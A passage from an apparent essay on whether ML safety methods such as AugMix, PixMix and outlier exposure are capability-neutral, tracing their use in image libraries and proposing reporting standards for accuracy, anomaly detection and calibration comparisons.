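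The author accepted that the correlations don't show causes and may not persist, but defended them as a practical starting point for finding problems that will remain as models grow. The author thought the method made most sense among models trained with the same techniques, or even within one family. Galil and colleagues' results for image classifiers support this advice, since accuracy and calibration had a strong positive relationship in some families and a strong negative one in others.

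The post also says that researchers would ideally find training techniques that tie as many safety properties as possible to capability, so that safety improves whenever capability does. This goal seems to conflict with capability-neutrality, but the conflict is smaller than it looks, because a training method may add no accuracy itself and still make every later gain in accuracy more useful for safety. Suppose that five extra points of accuracy usually bring two points of AUROC, but bring five points when developers use a new method. To detect this effect, researchers would have to train models of several sizes with and without the method and compare how fast AUROC rises with accuracy.

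### Where the image methods ended up

The case for neutrality would be weaker if developers had adopted AugMix, PixMix or outlier exposure to make their models more capable, whatever the inventors intended. Torchvision, PyTorch's general-purpose image library, offers AugMix for altering training images. Its documentation cites the AugMix paper, whose title gives robustness and uncertainty as the purpose. Torchvision implements only the image blending, so developers have to add the consistency loss themselves.

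The timm library, a large collection of image models and training code, also includes AugMix's consistency loss. One of its published recipes, promoted for its accuracy, uses that loss to train a ResNet-50 on images altered by RandAugment, a different augmentation method. The reported ImageNet accuracy is 79.04%. That figure alone doesn't show that the loss helped, because the recipe also differs from standard training in other ways.

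Two well-known recipes for making ResNet-50 more accurate use neither PixMix nor outlier exposure. *ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021) reached 80.4% accuracy with RandAugment, Mixup and CutMix. Torchvision's updated recipe reached about 80.9% with Mixup, CutMix and TrivialAugment, which applies one random alteration to each image. Both recipes therefore include Mixup and CutMix, which each lowered AUROC on ImageNet in the PixMix experiments. PixMix and outlier exposure appear mainly in research software such as OpenOOD, which includes both as anomaly-detection methods.

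This record gives little sign that the three methods drove progress in accuracy, but the record is weak evidence. A library may include a method that few people use, and even heavy use wouldn't show that the method made models more capable. Companies also rarely publish the augmentation settings of the systems they sell.

A method's stated purpose is no better as evidence of its effect. Ren and colleagues report that people increasingly use the term "scalable oversight", which began as a safety goal, for methods that improve performance in mathematics. They add that Google DeepMind has reported scores on part of a bias test as a safety result, although that part mainly measures the ability to answer questions. Conversely, Lee and colleagues used the loss from outlier exposure, an anomaly-detection method, to raise accuracy on both ordinary images and images altered by an attacker.

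### What researchers should report

Better reporting would settle much of this dispute. A paper that claims an improvement in safety without an appreciable gain in capability should include four comparisons:

1. **Accuracy at equal compute.** The total should cover every image the network processes and any search for good settings, so an equal number of passes through the data isn't enough.
2. **Detection at equal accuracy.** Researchers can make the baseline larger or train it for longer until the two networks are equally accurate. They should choose the matching pair on one set of images and compare it on another, because a tie in the selection data may be partly luck.
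3. **An ordinary-augmentation baseline.** The baseline should use a standard method such as AutoAugment, with settings tuned as carefully as those of the new method. Otherwise, both the accuracy gain and the safety gain may look larger than they would to a developer with a good recipe.
4. **Ablations that separate the two gains.** Each row should include clean accuracy as well as the safety measures, as in the PixMix ablation but not the AugMix one.

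A claim of neutrality also needs a threshold, the largest accuracy gain that still counts as neutral, and researchers should set it before the experiment. Finding no statistically significant gain isn't enough, because a small or noisy experiment will often miss a real one. If the threshold is 0.3 points, a measured gain of 0.1 points with a standard error of 0.14 doesn't establish neutrality, because the true gain could be almost 0.4.

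Comparing the two networks image by image makes the test more precise without extra data or computation. If $d$ is the share of $n$ test images on which exactly one of the networks is right, the standard error of a small difference in accuracy is about $\sqrt{d/n}$. On ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, with $d$ equal to 10%, the standard error is about 0.14 percentage points. Treating the two error rates as independent would give about 0.27. The formula covers only the variation from the choice of test images, so researchers should still repeat the training with several random starts.

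The safety measurements need similar care. Researchers should report anomaly-detection results for unfamiliar objects and scenes separately from results for noise, and they should test more than one detector, because Krumpl and colleagues found that a training method's effect depends heavily on the detector. For calibration, they should report RMS calibration error, since a lower Brier score may reflect only higher accuracy. Tests of language models should include a condition that requires an answer to every question, so that a change in how often the model abstains isn't mistaken for a change in how many questions it can answer correctly.
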